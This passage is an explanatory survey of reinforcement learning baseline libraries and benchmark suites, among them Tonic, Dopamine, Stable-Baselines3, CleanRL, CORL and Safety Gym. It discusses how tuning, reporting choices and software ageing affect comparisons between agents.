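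The drawback is that the lower bounds may be loose, and probably looser for some agents than for others. Default settings could lower the scores of an agent like MPO, which needs careful tuning, more than those of an agent that works with almost any settings. The bounds look tighter on the Gym and PyBullet tasks, where the best agents came close to the best published scores. On the Control Suite, many published results came from much longer training, so Tonic's scores there are a weaker guide to what the agents can eventually reach.

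### Checking the agents and adding a new one

A new library needs to be compared with an existing one, since all its agents may perform worse than they should. Pardo compared Tonic with Spinning Up, modifying Spinning Up to use separate test environments, with the same test schedule and seeds as Tonic, and rerunning its agents. The new results were compatible with those on Spinning Up's website, so the modifications probably did not break anything and are unlikely to explain Tonic's lead on four of the five tasks.

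To find out where such a lead might come from, Pardo trained variants of PPO with individual features switched off. Learning seemed slower without rescaled observations. PPO did best when time limits did not count as true endings. When they did count, it needed the remaining time as an extra input. The tests don't measure the effect of Tonic's third general improvement, the common range for actions, but they suggest that a library can improve all its baselines at once through features that aren't specific to any algorithm.

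Pardo then used the suite as intended, to test a new idea: an agent called TD4 that combines TD3's pair of critics with D4PG's prediction of whole return distributions. TD4 took only 93 lines of code because it reused the existing modules. Pardo compared it with TD3 and D4PG on ten tasks, and it did significantly better on six. The benchmark already included the TD3 and D4PG runs, so only TD4 needed training.

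The two agents that TD4 combines are sensible baselines because a combination is only worth having if it beats its components. But TD4 also sums five rewards before using its critics' estimates, so it differs from TD3 in more than the type of critic. A version of TD3 with five-step targets would have separated the two effects. None of the three agents was tuned, and with only ten tasks, a different selection could change how they compare.

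### Consistent settings in Dopamine

Tonic's agents each have their own default settings. *Dopamine* (Castro, Moitra and colleagues, 2018) uses the same settings for all four agents in its Atari library: DQN, C51, IQN and Rainbow. The team wanted these settings to be consistent, not optimal. C51 and IQN are relatives of DQN that, like D4PG, predict distributions of returns. The team ran each agent five times on each of 60 games, for a total of 1,200 runs, and released the logs and trained networks.

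| Setting | Dopamine, all agents | DQN, published | C51 and IQN, published | Rainbow, published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sticky actions | Yes | No | No | No |
| Training episode ends at | Game over | Lost life | Lost life | Lost life |
| Final share of random actions in training | 1% | 10% | 1% | 1% |
| Frames before learning starts | 80,000 | 200,000 | 200,000 | 80,000 |
| Frames between copies of the frozen network | 32,000 | 40,000 | 40,000 | 32,000 |

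Using the same settings for every agent can still favor one of them. In the last three rows, Dopamine's values match those published for Rainbow, so DQN, C51 and IQN ran with settings that suited a different agent.

On Seaquest, C51 was far ahead with the published settings, and Rainbow beat IQN, but IQN led from early in training with Dopamine's settings. The order stayed the same on Space Invaders. Several settings changed at once, so it is unclear which one mattered, and two games are too few to tell how often the order changes. Still, a new agent that beats C51 under Dopamine's settings may not beat C51 as configured in the original paper.

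The name "Rainbow" also needs caution, because Dopamine's version includes only three of the original's six extensions, the ones that Rainbow's developers had found most important. It is a good baseline as long as researchers specify which version they used.

### Tested libraries and single-file programs

Stable-Baselines3 grew out of OpenAI Baselines, whose developers wanted to prevent comparisons with faulty or untuned agents. Other programmers copied and improved that code in 2018, then rewrote it completely. *Stable-Baselines3* (Raffin, Hill and colleagues, 2021) describes the resulting library of seven common algorithms, including PPO, SAC, TD3 and DQN.

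The developers run automatic tests after every change, and these tests cover 95% of the code. A test can confirm, for example, that a replay memory returns the steps that were stored in it. It can't detect a defensible but unusual choice, such as reducing random actions early, because the program does what its author intended. The developers therefore also compare each agent's learning curve with published ones.

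Unlike Tonic, Stable-Baselines3 has a companion project with tuned settings. RL Baselines Zoo contains settings for simple control tasks, PyBullet robots and Atari games, found partly by automated search. A paper that reports "PPO from Stable-Baselines3" should therefore state whether it used the library's defaults or the tuned settings. For example, *MoralityGym* (2026), a benchmark for agents that have to follow moral rules, states that it used PPO from Stable-Baselines3 with default settings apart from a few listed exceptions, and two agents with safety limits from another library, OmniSafe, with largely default settings. Readers can see that the baselines had little tuning and that some of the differences between them may come from the code.

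*CleanRL* (Huang, Dossa and colleagues, 2021) puts every detail of an algorithm into a single file. Readers can find out how its PPO scales rewards or limits updates by reading one program, whereas in a modular library the answer may be spread over several files. The drawback is duplication, since a correction to a shared feature has to be made in every file that contains it. Raffin and colleagues made this objection to Spinning Up, which has a similar design, and compromised by sharing only widely used parts.

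A modular library makes it more likely that two baselines differ only in the ways intended, but putting a baseline in a single file makes it easier to see what it does and to change it.

### Stored runs in the Open RL Benchmark

Published learning curves are often hard to compare. *Open RL Benchmark* (Huang, Gallouédec et al., 2024) examined how influential papers draw them. Some plot returns from training, and others plot returns from separate tests. The shaded band around a curve can show a standard deviation, half a standard deviation, the full range of runs or a confidence interval, and some papers don't explain it. Several curves also appear to be smoothed, with no method stated.

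The Open RL Benchmark provides raw data from reinforcement learning runs. In 2024, it contained nearly 25,000 runs from a dozen libraries, including CleanRL, Stable-Baselines3 and OpenAI Baselines, totaling 72,000 hours of running time. Each record includes the hyperparameters, the exact command with its seed, and the version of every software package. For a CleanRL run, a tool prints the commands that install the right packages, download the program and repeat the run.

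Reusing stored runs saved work in one of the project's own experiments. PPO's critic normally learns from targets that mix real rewards with its own estimates. The researchers tested what happens when it learns from the rewards alone. They found stored PPO runs from Stable-Baselines3, retrieved the code and command behind them, changed the target, and trained the modified agent three times on each of 15 tasks. They needed only these 45 new runs because the results for standard PPO were already stored. The modified agent did worse than standard PPO on the Atari games and about equally well on the control tasks.

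The test was quick and reasonable, though three runs per task are few. The settings had also been chosen for the original target, which may have disadvantaged the modified agent.

Answering the same kind of question takes far more effort without stored runs. Cleanba's developers wanted to compare their platform, which trains agents on many processors, with earlier versions of an agent called IMPALA. The only results they found were smoothed curves for a set of games that didn't match the usual 57, and the original program was no longer maintained. They had to rerun the baselines themselves, and they added the results to the Open RL Benchmark.

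### CORL, a suite for fixed datasets

In *CORL*, Tarasov, Nikulin and colleagues (2022) applied CleanRL's single-file design to offline learning. They ran ten algorithms on 30 D4RL datasets with four seeds each and published the complete logs. Jackson and colleagues later praised CORL and CleanRL for making the logs of their final runs easy to find. JumpStart's released policies are a newer and much larger collection for the same purpose.

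Readers can use the logs to score the same runs by different rules. CORL reports two scores for each run, one for the final policy and one for the best policy at any point in training. The table shows the averages for six of the ten algorithms on D4RL's 100-point scale. AWAC imitates the recorded actions but gives more weight to those its critic rates highly. EDAC is related to SAC and uses many critics.

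| Algorithm | Final policy | Rank of 10 | Best policy | Rank of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReBRAC | 76.0 | 1 | 90.1 | 1 |
| AWAC | 62.0 | 2 | 76.9 | 2 |
| IQL | 61.9 | 3 | 76.5 | 3 |
| Decision Transformer | 48.3 | 4 | 54.6 | 9 |
| EDAC | 43.7 | 6 | 60.1 | 4 |
| CQL | 37.6 | 9 | 55.8 | 5 |

The top three algorithms in CORL are the same whether they are ranked by final policy or by best policy, but Decision Transformer drops from fourth on final policies to ninth on best ones. It gains little from using its best policy because its policy changes less during training, while CQL's best policy scores 18 points more than its final one. Luck also somewhat inflates the best-policy scores, since most tests had only ten episodes. A team that compares its own final policies with CORL's best ones, or its best with CORL's final ones, would get a badly distorted result.

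Here too, an overall average hides large differences between groups of datasets. EDAC has the highest average on the MuJoCo datasets, at 92.9, but scores zero on every AntMaze dataset.

Tuning effort was not quite equal. The team used the original papers' settings as far as possible, but CQL's did not work as well as its developers had claimed, so the team tuned it heavily for each group of tasks. In the mazes, its critics needed five hidden layers, a depth that hurt performance elsewhere. Some settings for IQL and CQL also failed when the team moved them from JAX to PyTorch, two software frameworks for neural networks. Tarasov also led the development of ReBRAC, the winner, so the team knew its settings unusually well. Its 14-point lead is probably too large for this to explain all of it.

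CORL also includes six algorithms that learn first from a dataset and then by trial and error. An algorithm that does well in the first stage does not necessarily do well in the second. AWAC was designed for this two-stage training, but its average score fell from 20.0 to 18.6 during the second stage, while ReBRAC's rose from 56.1 to 84.5.

### Safety Gym and the test of constrained agents

Some suites measure more than reward. *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei, 2019) introduced Safety Gym, where simulated robots must reach goals, press buttons or push boxes without doing anything unsafe. For example, a step in which the robot enters a danger zone or hits a moving object has a cost of 1. In the paper's experiments, each episode lasted 1,000 steps, and agents were supposed to keep the average cost per episode at or below 25.

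Ordinary PPO and TRPO ignore the cost. Their Lagrangian versions maximise

return − λ × (cost − limit)

and adjust the penalty weight λ during training. It rises while the cost is above the limit and falls when the cost is below it. Constrained policy optimisation (CPO), an earlier relative of TRPO, instead calculates from scratch at each update how strongly to penalise the cost.

The table shows averages over 18 environments, on scales where PPO scores 1. Excess cost is the amount above the limit.

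| Agent | Return | Excess cost |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| TRPO | 1.09 | 1.13 |
| CPO | 0.78 | 0.59 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.33 | 0.02 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.03 |

If PPO's cost in some environment were 75, it would exceed the limit of 25 by 50. CPO's excess cost of 0.59 would then correspond to a cost of about 55, more than twice the limit. Ray and colleagues ranked every agent that broke the limit below every agent that stayed within it, so CPO's higher return didn't help its ranking. The Lagrangian agents nearly stayed within the limit, but they got almost no return with the four-legged robot, so they may have been safer partly because they achieved very little.

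This result contradicted the original CPO paper, in which CPO outperformed a Lagrangian method. It is more credible than most reversals because Achiam was the lead author of that paper and had no obvious reason to want CPO to do worse. But the researchers left out a component of the original method that predicted failures. They also used only three seeds and tuned the algorithms by hand, and they warned that their scores did not represent the best each algorithm could do.

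In the later benchmark *SafeOR-Gym* (2025), which uses industrial planning problems instead of robots, CPO was among the three most stable methods, along with TRPO-Lagrangian and FOCOPS. Its poor result in Safety Gym therefore doesn't hold for every kind of task.

*CRAX* compared seven constrained methods, not including CPO, on eight tasks at three difficulty levels each, and none was best in every case. P3O, which raises its penalty when the agent breaks the limit, had the highest reward of any safe agent in 8 of the 24 cases, and FOCOPS did in 6. PPO-Lagrangian did in only 2, but it stayed within the limit in 96% of cases, compared with 71% for P3O. The choice of method therefore depends on whether the user can tolerate violations and correct them later. A single setting can also change which of these methods is ahead, as PPO's clipping limit did on one CRAX task.

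Such comparisons are becoming much faster to run. CRAX simulates thousands of robots at once on a graphics processor, and its full evaluation took two weeks on one processor. The researchers estimate that the same runs would take nearly a year in Safety-Gymnasium, Safety Gym's successor. At that speed, researchers have time to tune a suite's baselines instead of using default settings.

### Using a suite in a new comparison

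If a team wants to compare a new exploration rule for SAC with standard agents from a suite, it makes sense to start with the suite's own results before introducing anything new.

The team should first reproduce a published learning curve on one or two tasks, using the suite's unmodified code and the package versions it lists. The whole curve is more informative than the final score because a delay at the start may reveal a different exploration schedule, even if both runs end at the same level. The curves need not match exactly, since graphics processors add some randomness. If they clearly differ, something is wrong with the installation or the versions, and the cause is much easier to find before the team adds a new algorithm.

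The team then reruns the baseline in its own setup, with its own environment version, time limit and test schedule, as Pardo did with Spinning Up. If the score changes a lot, the team needs to explain why before continuing. It should also tune the baseline at this stage.

Stored results can replace some of these runs if they meet the same conditions as scores copied from a paper. The versions of the agent's code and the main software packages should also match. The team needs the score of every run, because an average from a figure isn't enough to calculate a confidence interval for the difference.

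A few fresh runs are a useful check, but a weak one. Suppose ten stored runs average 5,000 with a standard deviation of 500, and three fresh runs average 4,900. If the conditions really match, the difference between the two averages has a standard deviation of

500 × √(1/10 + 1/3) ≈ 329

The gap would have to exceed about 645 points to be significant at the usual 5% threshold, so a gap of 100 points is no cause for concern. But this check would miss a true mismatch of 500 points about two times in three. If the team expects the new rule to gain only a few hundred points, it should rerun the baseline in full.

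The team should add the new method only after that, preferably to the same program, so that the two versions of SAC differ only in the exploration rule. Both need the same tuning budget and fresh test seeds. If the team publishes its complete logs, including those of the baseline, the next group can start from them.

### How suites age

A suite can stop working even if nobody changes its code. Safety Gym relied on mujoco-py, a package that connected Python programs to the MuJoCo simulator, and support for it ended after 2021. *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) rebuilt the environments without mujoco-py, added 16 algorithms, and adjusted two robots that had tended to shake too much. These changes improved the suite, but scores from the old version are no longer comparable with new ones.

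Stored results can also disappear. The developers of TF-Agents, another library, had linked to training logs on a public website that was due to close. The Open RL Benchmark keeps its logs, but Huang and colleagues acknowledge that it has no version history for its runs. Researchers who rely on those runs should therefore list the exact ones in their paper and keep a copy of the data.

When maintainers fix a bug in an agent such as PPO, its earlier scores no longer apply to the current program. The cleanest solution is to give the corrected program a new version number, rerun the benchmark and keep the old results under the old number. Stable-Baselines3 reduces the problem by putting experimental features in a separate collection and avoiding changes that would break users' programs.

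The agents and tasks also become dated. A suite from 2018 can still run but lack the strongest baselines of 2026. Tasks that nearly every agent solves can no longer be used to separate good algorithms from better ones. CRAX includes three difficulty levels partly for this reason.

Recent papers show which suites researchers still use. Stable-Baselines3 and OmniSafe supplied the baselines for MoralityGym in February 2026, and RLDISCOVER used CleanRL's SAC in October. *CSPO* (2026) compares its new safe-learning method with eleven older ones on nine Safety-Gymnasium tasks. CRAX's developers, who released their suite in June 2026, call Safety-Gymnasium the most widely used benchmark of its kind. Continued use of the older suites shows that their code still runs, but not that anyone is still fixing it.

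A project's public record of changes is better evidence of maintenance. Pardo considered a library inactive if it had gone a year without a major update. In a 2021 comparison, Raffin and colleagues counted the changes that maintainers had approved in the previous six months: 222 for RLlib, 85 for Tianshou, 75 for Stable-Baselines3 and none for OpenAI Baselines. Those numbers are five years old, so a team choosing a suite today should look up the current ones. It should also check that the suite installs with current software and that someone answers bug reports.
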